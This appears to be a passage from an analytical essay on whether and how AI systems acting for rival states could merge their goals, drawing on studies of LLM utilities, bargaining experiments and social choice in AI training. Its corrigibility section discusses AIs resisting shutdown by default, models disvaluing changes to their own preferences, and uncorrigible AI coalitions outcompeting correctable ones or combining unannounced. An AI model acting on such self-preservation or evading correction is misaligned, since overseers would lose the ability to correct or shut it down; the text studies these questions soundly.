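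Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested more directly whether averaging achieves a chosen compromise. They trained versions of a language model to be helpful and harmless, with the weight on helpfulness rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. To reach a weight of 0.3, for example, they averaged the small sets of parameters added to the model in the 0.2 and 0.4 versions, then compared the result with a model trained directly at 0.3. Averaging helped to fill the gaps between versions, but it didn't consistently match direct training, even though the averaged versions were only 0.2 apart.

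They also found that it can be hard to measure whether a compromise has succeeded. In tests that paired helpfulness with honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following, every trained model scored worse than the original on the second goal, so the goals seemed to conflict. But the models were also writing very long and repetitive answers. When the researchers limited repetition, the scores for both goals rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A state that saw similar scores might accuse the other state of corrupting the merged agent, when much of the problem came from how the agent wrote its answers and how the reward model scored them.

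Averaging works better when developers train the models with merging in mind. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reported that models each trained on a mixture of rewards combine into a model much closer to the best compromise than models trained on one reward each. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for models that learn from example answers. Merging specialists often caused sharp losses in some areas, or made the merged model confuse its modes for answering with and without extended reasoning. The remedy was to train each specialist mainly on its own objective but partly on the others, which gave the best average results on two small models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B. The method has not been tested on models trained with reinforcement learning, which many developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

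Two rival states are unlikely to prepare their AIs in this way. If A and B come from different pre-training runs, averaging their parameters will probably produce a useless network, and if they have different designs, the parameters may not even correspond. Training a new network on a weighted sum is more promising. But in these experiments the researchers controlled every model and chose every reward, so nobody tried to sabotage the compromise or hide a goal. A method that sometimes misses its target without any sabotage gives little protection against a party that tries to make it fail.

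### Correctable AIs and mergers

A successor that A and B can verify may still be unacceptable to the states that own them. An AI is corrigible if it lets certain people correct it or shut it down. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2014 that developers look for ways to build corrigible AIs. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains why AIs aren't corrigible by default. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A successor that maximizes a weighted sum of two goals would have the same reason to resist shutdown by either state.

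In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that a corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. Suppose A accepts correction from its state and B accepts correction from nobody. If A's state can correct the merged agent, it can wait until B has transferred its resources and then remove B's goal, so B won't join. If A's state can't correct the merged agent, a corrigible A shouldn't hand over resources that the state would no longer control. Dai concluded that an approach to AI safety that aims to keep AIs competitive must also preserve their ability to coordinate. Otherwise, AIs that accept correction could lose ground to coalitions of AIs that don't.

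One reply is that the owners can take part in the deal. If both AIs are corrigible, the two states could require joint consent for any change to the successor's goal. They would still have to decide who can shut the successor down. If either state can do so alone, it can threaten a shutdown whenever it wants better terms. If both must agree, neither state can stop a successor that harms it but suits the other. This doesn't help when B has no owners, since B would have to accept human control that it has so far avoided.

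Another suggestion is to postpone choosing a goal. A and B could build a caretaker that only gathers and protects resources, then toss a coin to decide which side controls it. The winner's owners would have an agent they could correct. Dai objected that the coin toss favours parties that don't mind risk. In the fuel example, half the fuel is worth 7.07 to each AI, but an even chance of all of it is worth only 5. If only A valued fuel in proportion to its amount, A would value the toss and half the fuel equally. Using the toss as the fallback in a negotiation would therefore strengthen A's position and weaken B's.

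Corrigible AIs could also rely on trade or enforceable treaties instead of merging. They would lose only the extra benefit of a merger, which nobody has measured. AIs without owners don't have a clear advantage yet, because they can't verify a successor's goal either. If inspection improves enough for two AIs to trust a successor with everything they own, the same tools may help people check the goals of their own AIs. Owners might then let an AI they had checked join a merger they couldn't reverse.

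## What today's AI systems show

The AIs in the earlier examples, A and B, have a known utility for every plan. Real models don't come with a list of utilities, which a weighted sum requires. Researchers have to find out from a model's behaviour whether it has stable preferences at all.

### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two possible states of the world they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 short descriptions, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

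To turn these frequencies into utilities, they assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve. If outcome *x* has an average utility of μ(*x*) and a variance of σ²(*x*), the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the two averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If the gap between them equals the square root in the formula, it chooses the better one 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched a model's choices, then tested how well these numbers predicted its preferences.

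The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Larger models were also more decisive and had fewer cycles in which they preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle.

This method infers the distance between two outcomes from how inconsistently the model chooses between them, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries. If a model chose *x* over *y* every time, its choices would show only that it ranks *x* higher. Mazeika and colleagues therefore checked the fitted utilities against lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The utility of a lottery should equal the average utility of its prizes, and larger models came closer to this. The same held when the model had to estimate the odds itself, for example when the lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and the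 prizes were wins by particular Democratic candidates.

They also found that a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a network's internal activity as its input, could predict the utilities. In larger models, it did almost as well as the direct fit. This makes Dai's suggestion that AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes look a little more practical. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses to make decisions, so finding the utilities this way is only a first step towards extracting an evaluator that a successor could rely on.

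Larger models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues think comes from overlapping training data. AIs with similar goals would have less to compromise on when merging, but similar views on topics like public policy don't help much if two states have instructed their AIs to serve opposed interests. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. An AI with this attitude would have a reason not to rewrite its goals, and might prefer to build a joint successor instead.

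### Changing the question

In the most widely noticed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two answer scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

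GPT-4o may be nearly indifferent, so that a forced choice makes slight preferences look large. Or it may have learned that it should answer such questions neutrally. The neutral answers are compatible with GPT-4o having a utility function, since a utility function allows indifference, but they show that the function depends on how one asks. A merged agent built from the forced choices would have a ten-to-one exchange rate that GPT-4o's answers don't support when it can choose neutrality.

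Wording can matter even more than the answer scale. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models faced two logically equivalent versions of the same choice. They chose option B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses to one version and 68.8% of 1,640 responses to the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions assume that preferences depend on outcomes, regardless of how those outcomes are described. If a model's preferences change this much with the description, a rival negotiating with it could gain as much by drafting the text as by making threats.

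Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that the order of models' preferences among investments was fairly stable, but the strength of those preferences was not. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with a stated average return and level of risk. For models with public parameters, they measured the strength of a preference directly from the score the model gave each possible answer. The models ranked investments consistently and avoided any investment that had both a lower return and a higher risk than another. But moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other.

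The outcome of bargaining depends on how strongly each agent prefers the options. When B falsely reported that Q was worth 3 instead of 6, Nash's rule switched from Q to a lottery that favoured B. An AI whose strength of preference shifts with the layout of the options could cause the same switch without lying, and neither side could predict which of them would benefit. For A and B, at least, Q is selected under a wide range of weights, so small errors in the utilities often wouldn't change the outcome.

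Every model Buchanan and Foster tested was risk-averse, but the degree varied by developer. They also trained one open model to have specific levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Since Nash's rule gives a smaller share to the more risk-averse party, a state could improve its terms by training the risk aversion out of its AI before negotiations. The experiment covers only a narrow set of investment choices, so it doesn't show that training can adjust an AI's broader goals as precisely.

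### Preferences that cost something

A model gives up nothing when it only states a preference, such as for having a parrot. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choice more consequential by having 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, carry out whichever task they picked. Each model chose one option from each of 900 pairs of questions to answer and 720 pairs of professional tasks.

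More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. Part of this trend came from weaker models that tended to choose an option because of its position. Among the 13 models without a strong position bias, the correlation for the professional tasks was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues still count position bias as incoherence, which is right for a merger because no utility function over outcomes can represent an agent that chooses by position.

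The models preferred the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Their favourite questions were designed to elicit what models write when free to write anything, which is mostly contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. A joint goal that two AIs derived from their own choices could therefore include things that neither state had asked for.

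Choosing a task is very different from working towards a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won a competition, and varied whether the model ranked that outcome high or low.

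A panel of three language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, which is no better than chance. The models writing the pieces could have done better, since directly asking them to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%. Their work did get worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no stated cause.

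This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the fitted utilities as goals. Dai's argument that AIs will merge assumes they want certain outcomes enough to give up everything they own for them. In this experiment, the outcomes a model ranked highest didn't even lead it to write a better essay. But essays are a limited test, and an AI trained to pursue objectives independently for weeks may behave differently.

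How an AI handles risk within a job might also reveal its goals. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on medical decisions. Each model saw a patient's data and could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how likely the disease was.

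They needed both answers because the same decision can reflect different values, depending on the beliefs behind it. If a model cannot defer and starts to diagnose a disease when it thinks the chance is 20%, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, because a 20% risk of the first matters as much to it as an 80% risk of the second. If it thought the chance was 50% at that point, the same diagnosis would imply that it treats the two errors as equally bad. Two AIs that tried to infer each other's goals from behaviour would face the same difficulty, and would have to work out beliefs and utilities together.

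The models' decisions were partly consistent with a single set of costs. But all the models struggled to describe the costs that best explained their own decisions, and to adopt different costs when instructed to. An honest AI could therefore mislead its partner in a merger because it doesn't know its own utility function. It also seems unwise to create a merged agent by telling an existing model the agreed formula. These models are closer to the AIs in Dai's second answer, which lack an explicit statement of their values and would have to negotiate a successor case by case.

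### Bargaining over a road

Even without a common goal, AIs could gain much of what a merger offers if they bargained well. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of a language model bargain over road space, one representing self-driving cars and the other human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both agents publicly claimed a share of the road. Once their claims totaled 100% or less, the bargaining ended, each agent got the share it had claimed, and any remaining space went unused. If they never reached a deal, the rules divided the whole road in proportion to traffic. Each round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10%.

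The researchers told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to seek a fair division. They ran 1,080 trials covering 45 mixtures of traffic, with and without background information about traffic flow and safety. A deal counted as efficient if it used more than a set share of the road.

With the background information, two fair-minded agents reached a deal in 99.26% of trials, but only 72.59% of trials passed the efficiency threshold. Two aggressive agents reached a deal in 31.85% of trials, and nearly all their deals were efficient. The fair pair still reached more efficient deals overall, with 98 in 135 trials compared with 42 for the aggressive pair.

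The aggressive agents did worst when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense, reaching a deal in one of 15 trials. When they failed to agree, each side got half the road after four rounds of delay, which was worth 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.33. This fallback left no road unused, but the delay reduced its value by about a third. Both sides would have done better with any first-round deal that gave each of them more than a third of the road.

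The fair agents wasted space partly because of the rules. If each claims 40% in the first round, the talks end and nobody can take up the other 20%. A merged agent could avoid this by allocating the whole road, so the experiment illustrates one kind of gain that merging could bring. But a rule that splits any unclaimed space would achieve the same thing without requiring either agent to give up its separate goal.

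The effect of telling an agent to be fair also depended on which side it represented. When only the agent for self-driving cars was told to be fair, 83.70% of trials ended in a deal. When only the agent for human drivers was, 54.81% did, rising to 70.37% without the background information. With that information, the agent for human drivers could cite slow reactions and the need for larger safety gaps to present a large claim as fair. Two states that told a merged agent to "treat both sides fairly" could similarly disagree about what counts as fair.

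Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model far behind the best available in late 2026, and each set of conditions had only three trials, so these rates are a poor guide to how frontier models would bargain. A stronger model should easily notice that 20% of the road is going to waste. It might still reach deadlock, because two capable agents can also hold out for more than half, each expecting the other to give way.

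Training data may be another source of bad bargains. Singh and colleagues compared outcomes with Nash's solution and report that standard generative models trained on one collection of human negotiations achieved almost none of the possible joint gains. People often accept an early offer instead of looking for a better one, and the models reproduced this habit. Steering a model towards a larger product of the parties' gains improved efficiency by 20 to 60 percentage points across two collections of human negotiations. Language models also learn from human writing and could inherit the same habit, but the habit seems easier to correct than a conflict of goals.

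### When a group counts as one agent

AIs might also come to act as one agent without formally merging. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test for this that compares two causal models of the same situation. A detailed model includes every member of the group, and a simple model replaces them with a single agent pursuing some goal. The group counts as one agent if both models give the same results, including after somebody intervenes, for instance by changing the rewards. The test needs interventions because almost any fixed pattern of behaviour fits some goal after the fact. An agent indifferent to everything fits every pattern, so the researchers also require the agent's behaviour to change with its circumstances.

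Their example of two agents with a shared utility, like the earlier case of the two doors, shows how strict the test is. Suppose both copies get 2 if they both go left, 1 if they both go right, and 0 if they separate. If each makes the best response to the other, the detailed model has two stable results, both left and both right. A single agent controlling both copies would always send them left, so the simple model has only one. Because the two models give different results, the pair doesn't count as one agent.

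The result changes if each copy chooses as though it were moving first and the other would adapt. Each then expects 2 from going left and 1 from going right, so both go left, which is what a single agent controlling both would choose. They could still fail to match if both doors were equally good, because each copy might pick a different door and expect the other to follow. So even after two AIs have rewritten themselves to pursue the same weighted sum, they need a way to coordinate their choices, which a single joint successor would not.

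Jørgensen and colleagues also applied the test to voting, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and checked whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the predictions with a baseline that assumed nothing would change.

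| How a country decides | Prediction error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Highest total utility, with payments that reward honest reports | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 88.6% lower |
| Citizen drawn at random decides | 9.3% higher |

The first method works so well because each country maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities, which is itself a utility function of the assumed form. Harsanyi's theorem leads one to expect this. Under Gibbard's theorem, those who want honest reports without payments are left with drawing a dictator at random. This method makes a country behave least like one agent, because the country's goal depends on who is drawn. A merger avoids this problem if it draws lots only once and the result governs every later decision.

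Outsiders could use the test to detect AIs that have in effect combined without announcing it. They would have to intervene and watch how the AIs respond, which they may not be able to do with another state's AIs. Even a positive result would not show whether the AIs had merged or were only close allies.

### Behaving alike without acting as one

AIs can also behave alike without forming one agent. Wang and colleagues let their 20 models, which came from ten developers, write essays on any topic, and another language model classified 84% of the 400 essays as contemplative. The models also ranked types of question in much the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models.

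Each model made its choices alone, though someone who saw only the results might suspect coordination. Similar training could explain the resemblance without any negotiation or commitment. The models had less in common once they had tools. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members behave alike still can't count as one agent if every member keeps to a fixed policy whatever changes in the rest of the system. Models that all favour the same topics could be such a group. To find out, researchers would have to change what the models' choices lead to and see whether the models adjust together.

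Similar tastes are therefore weak evidence that present AIs are on their way to merging. The shared tastes could still matter to a state that forbade its AIs to merge with a rival's, because both sides' AIs might favor the same answers to questions their instructions didn't cover.

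## From people to groups to the groups' AIs

So far A and B have each had one utility function, but each acts for a state whose citizens disagree. Somebody has to combine the citizens' preferences into a goal for the state's AI before the two AIs can combine their goals. A merger between groups therefore combines preferences twice, and the first step can throw away information that the second step needs.

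### Majorities of majorities

Suppose five groups of five people must decide together whether to adopt a plan. In three of the groups, three people want the plan, and everyone else opposes it. If each group's AI reports only what most of its members want, the plan wins by three groups to two, although only 9 of the 25 people want it. With more and larger groups, the share of people in favour can fall almost to a quarter, because the plan needs only a bare majority in a bare majority of the groups.

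Political scientists call this the referendum paradox. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2016) mentions the well-known case of the 2000 US presidential election, when George W. Bush won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) estimates how often the paradox occurs if every possible vote total in a district is equally likely. With two candidates and three large districts of equal size, the less popular candidate wins one election in eight.

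The AIs can avoid the paradox by passing on their members' utilities in full. If the result is worth 1 to each person who gets their way and −1 to each person who doesn't, the plan is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to each of the three divided groups and −5 to each of the other two. The total is 3 − 10 = −7, so an agent that maximizes the plain sum rejects the plan.

This works because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With two groups of two people, the joint goal is

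*U* = *W*₁(*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂) + *W*₂(*w*₃*U*₃ + *w*₄*U*₄)

where the small *w*'s are the weights that each AI gives its own members and the large *W*'s are the weights that the merged agent gives the groups. The first person's overall weight is *W*₁*w*₁. If these products stay the same, it doesn't matter how the people are divided into groups.

However, this works only if nobody rescales the utilities between the two steps. If each group's utilities must run from 0 to 1, a group that is split 3 to 2 counts as much as a unanimous one, and the plan wins again. Each AI also has a reason to hide dissent within its group. If the AIs of the three divided groups all claim that their groups are unanimous, the total becomes 15 − 10 = 5 and the plan goes ahead. The other AIs could detect this lie only by examining the preferences of people they don't represent.

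Nash's rule has the same weakness, because its result doesn't depend on the units of each group's utility. Suppose a breakdown in talks would leave each group as badly off, in total, as the option it likes less. If the plan goes ahead with probability *p*, three groups gain in proportion to *p* and two in proportion to 1 − *p*. The rule maximizes *p*³(1 − *p*)², so it gives the plan a 60% chance. The unanimous groups have five times as much at stake as the others, but this doesn't affect the result. The result does depend on the fallback. If a breakdown would instead leave every person as badly off as losing the vote, the rule would reject the plan.

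### Equal groups or equal people

Under Nash's rule, a group's share also doesn't depend on how many people it contains. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues) studies a version of the rule for groups that divide something and then share it among their members. Three people who bargain separately over a cake get a third each. If two of them form a group, the group gets half, so its members get a quarter each and the outsider gets the other half. The two lose by merging, the reverse of the earlier trick in which A gained by splitting into two agents. *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* (Chae and Heidhues) finds that forming a group never benefits its members in this kind of bargaining, where nothing happens without everyone's consent. It can benefit them in other situations.

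A weighted sum raises the same question when each AI reports its citizens' average utility. If two states get equal weights, a person in a state of 1 million counts ten times as much as a person in a state of 10 million. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a family of bargaining rules that includes equal weights. Each rule makes a group's bargaining power proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent α ≥ 0, and α = 0 gives every group equal power.

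| α | Power of the large state relative to the small one | Power per person in the small state relative to the large one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Equal weights for states suit those who see a merger as a treaty between sovereign equals, while weights proportional to population suit those who think states matter only because of the people in them. A small state may refuse to join under population weights, since its AI would start with only 1/11 of the total weight. In practice, the weights may follow neither principle, because under the bargaining rules discussed earlier they depend on what each side could get alone and how long it can wait.

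How a group organises itself can also affect the terms it gets. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi model two countries negotiating a treaty to divide a fixed amount of resources. A country's size has no effect on the total it can expect. A country gets more, and shares it more equally, if ratification requires a larger majority. Delegating the decision to a committee has the opposite effects. If this holds for AIs, a state that lets its AI sign a merger without asking anyone could get worse terms than one whose citizens must approve it.

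### Penrose's square-root rule

The statistician Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise in 1946, when governments were setting up the United Nations. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) describes his aim as giving every citizen the same influence on decisions. Each state sends one delegate, who casts the state's whole vote the way most of its citizens want. A citizen can change the outcome only if the state's other citizens are evenly split and the delegate's vote decides the result.

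If the citizens vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of an even split in a state of *n* people is about

√(2/(π*n*))

A citizen's chance of swaying their delegate is about 1 in 1,250 in a state of 1 million people and 1 in 4,000 in a state of 10 million. The larger state has ten times the population, but its citizens are only 3.16 times less likely to sway their delegate. To make up for this, the larger state's delegate should be decisive 3.16 times as often. In general, a delegate's chance of being decisive should be proportional to the square root of the state's population.

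A delegate's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often that delegate decides the outcome. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) give an example of three countries with populations of 1, 1 and 3. If the delegates' votes are weighted in proportion to population, the third delegate always gets its way and the other two have no influence.

Penrose's assumption that citizens vote independently is hard to believe, since people in one country share an economy and often a language and news media. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* also questions it, and works out how the weights change when votes within a state are correlated. Barberà and Jackson reach a similar result by finding the weights that maximize total utility. If people care equally about the result, a delegate's weight should equal the expected margin by which citizens who agree with the delegate's vote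 outnumber those who disagree. For example, a split of 62% to 38% gives a margin of 24% of the population. When citizens vote independently, the margin grows only with the square root of the population, because individual differences tend to cancel out. If large and small countries instead have the same number of like-minded blocs, the margin grows in proportion to the population.

Kurz and colleagues also drop the assumption of only two options and consider choices along a scale, such as a tax rate. Each delegate represents the middle opinion in its state. If the states are large and opinions within each state are at all correlated, citizens have equal influence when the delegates' Shapley values are proportional to their states' populations. So for real states, there is a stronger argument for making influence proportional to population.

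These rules are all meant to limit the damage from reducing a state's opinion to a single position. In the example with populations of 1, 1 and 3, suppose each person is equally likely to want either option, and gets 1 if their choice wins and −1 otherwise. Weights proportional to population give an expected total of 1.5, while one vote per country gives 1.75. If each delegate reported the full count of its citizens' preferences, the total would be 1.875, the same as in a direct vote. An AI can report a full count, or a full set of utilities, as easily as a single position. If A and B do this honestly, they can give every person equal weight without needing a square root.

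Under Barberà and Jackson's rule, a large country with a dictator whose votes are unrelated to what the people want gets less weight than a smaller country whose delegate follows public opinion. Likewise, the size of a group's population is no reason to give weight to an AI that serves only the group's ruler.

### Combining preferences in AI training

AI developers already have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In 2024, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory should guide how developers do this. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarizes the argument, people will go on disagreeing, so developers need to combine their views in a principled way instead of searching for one true preference.

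In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This treats people as though they all shared one opinion and any disagreement were noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model would rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule, if developers knew how the public would choose between every pair of answers and the model could give any answer any score. It would therefore tend to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate.

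Like the Borda count, the method is also sensitive to near-copies. Adding a slightly reworded version of one answer can change the scores of all the others, just as A could break a tie by proposing a wasteful version of P. Developers can correct for this by giving less weight to very similar answers, but they have to decide how similar answers must be to count.

Real reward models can't give every answer an independent score, because one set of parameters has to score them all. The parameters that best fit the comparisons overall can still rank one answer above another when every person prefers the second. Some developers also replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. This repeats the mistake of the five groups, because it records a vote of 3 to 2 the same way as a vote of 5 to 0.

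Even an exact record of everyone's choices would not show how much they cared. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this can matter. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses answer *x* over answer *y* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

where *u* is the person's utility function and β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If β is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could give people divided by the average utility that the trained model gives them, in the worst case. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

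(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, so for some populations even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average utility, however many people take part. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because weak and strong preferences produce the same choices when β is very high. When β is low, people with weak preferences often choose at random, which shows that they don't care much.

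The table shows how distortion grows when β is large. Developers usually limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour during training, so there are two cases.

| Method | No limit on change | Limited change |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, and sometimes unlimited |

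Nash learning trains a model whose answers, on average, win at least as many comparisons as they lose against those of any rival model. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of this contest, not to Nash's bargaining rule. If majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, the model gives each answer some of the time.

These bounds describe the worst possible populations, and real ones may be much easier to serve. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tested several methods on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28. The paper's own method reduced this to 1.08 by giving different groups different recommendations. That method also extends the best possible bound to every group at once, even when people belong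 to several groups.

A chatbot can recommend different coffees to different people, but a merged agent choosing between plans P, Q and R must pick one for both states. Serving each group separately therefore helps only with decisions that can differ between groups.

Asking people more questions would help with shared decisions too. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent public produces the same even vote as one split equally between two passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to reveal the whole distribution of preferences. Developers could then maximize a sum, a product or any other measure of welfare. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

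### AI mediators and delegates

An AI can also help people agree among themselves before it speaks for them. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported a trial of the Habermas machine, a system of language models that drafted statements for small groups of people in the United Kingdom who disagreed about political questions. The system predicted how each person would rank the drafts, used a voting rule to select one, and revised it after the group criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a plan, because endorsing a statement doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

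Talks like these are slow, and a merged agent would face far more decisions than citizens could discuss. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI should often work out what people would agree to without asking them. In an important and unfamiliar case, it could bring the people together. In other cases, it could simulate a negotiation between models of those people, or apply a rule based on earlier agreements. It could choose the method that maximizes the expected product of everyone's gains, minus a penalty for the effort the method takes. In an experiment, they found that a simple prompt could encourage a language model to weigh accuracy against effort when choosing a method.

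Simulated bargaining removes one of the main protections of a real negotiation, a person's ability to reject a bad offer. An AI simulating that person may accept the offer on their behalf, and they might never find out. The more decisions an AI simulates, the more important it is that people can check and correct how it represents them.

The road experiment by Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) came closer to testing AIs as delegates, because one language model bargained on behalf of human drivers. However, the researchers wrote its instructions, and no driver told it what to ask for. The Habermas machine did learn what people thought, but it did not bargain with another group. An AI that represents a state would have to do both, and errors about what people think would carry over into its bargaining.

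### People without an AI at the table

Levine and colleagues' ideal is an agreement among everyone a decision might affect, but a merger includes only those whose AIs take part. Suppose plan Q would pollute a river in a third state that has no AI in the merger. On the scale used for A's and B's utilities, the damage to that state is −20. Plans P and R would not affect the third state. With equal weights, A and B still choose Q, because it scores 14 for them. If the third state counted equally, Q would score −6, and P and R would score 10 each. Under the stricter standard that everyone affected must gain, A and B would have to compensate the third state or give up Q.

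A state's own AI may also overlook some of its citizens. Kurz and colleagues note that if some social groups rarely vote, a delegate's position can be far from the typical citizen's. The same can happen in AI training, where a few people compare answers on behalf of everyone who will use the model. If a firm's AI acts only for the owners, its duty is even narrower, and the firm's workers and customers count only if another AI represents them.

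Other people may count more than once. Suppose a state of 1 million people and a firm with 1,000 owners merge their AIs with equal weights, and each AI reports the average utility of the people it acts for. If the owners are also citizens of the state, each owner has about 1,000 times as much weight as any other citizen. So when the principals are groups, weighting by principal rather than by agent can still give people very unequal weights. To give each person equal weight, the parties would have to know exactly whom each AI acts for, correct for the overlaps, and appoint someone to represent anyone no AI represents.

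## How cheap coordination shifts power between groups

If AIs can cooperate more easily than people, some of the groups they act for will benefit more than others. One group may outgrow its rivals because its AIs work together better, or two groups may combine against a third. Inside each group, the people the AIs obey may gain power that everyone else loses.

### Why organisations stop growing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argued that AI could make organisations far larger than they are today. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people do.) The argument has five steps:

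1. Many industries reward size. A large company spreads its fixed costs over more sales, for example, and a network is worth more to each user when more people use it.
2. People in an organisation have different aims, so managers must monitor them, and some workers hide information or compete for position. These costs grow faster than headcount, and at some size they cancel the benefits of further growth.
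3. AGI workers that share a goal avoid these costs. They may share it because they have merged, or because they are copies of one system that obeys a single chief executive.
4. Companies staffed by such workers can keep growing. If only efficiency mattered, it might be best for copies of one AGI to run the whole economy.
5. Some governments will foresee this, put their country's productive resources under one AGI, and outcompete countries that refuse.

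Dai's list of benefits from size includes better pricing between monopolies. Suppose one firm is the only maker of a machine part that costs 20 to produce, and another is the only maker of the machine, whose only cost is the part. Nobody buys the machine at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 adds one buyer. If the firms are separate, the first charges 60 for the part and the second charges 80 for the machine. They sell 20 machines and make a joint profit of 1,200. If they merge, they can treat the part as costing 20 and charge customers only 60 for the machine, which raises sales to 40 and profit to 1,600.

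The second and third steps depend on how fast coordination costs grow as the organisation grows. Suppose each worker produces 30, and the organisation has a fixed cost of 1,000 and a coordination cost of 0.1*n* per worker, where *n* is the number of workers. The net value per worker is then 30 − 1,000/*n* − 0.1*n*.

| Coordination cost per worker | Best size | Net value per worker |
|---|---|---|
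| 0.1*n* | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001*n* | 1,000 | 28 |
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 30 |

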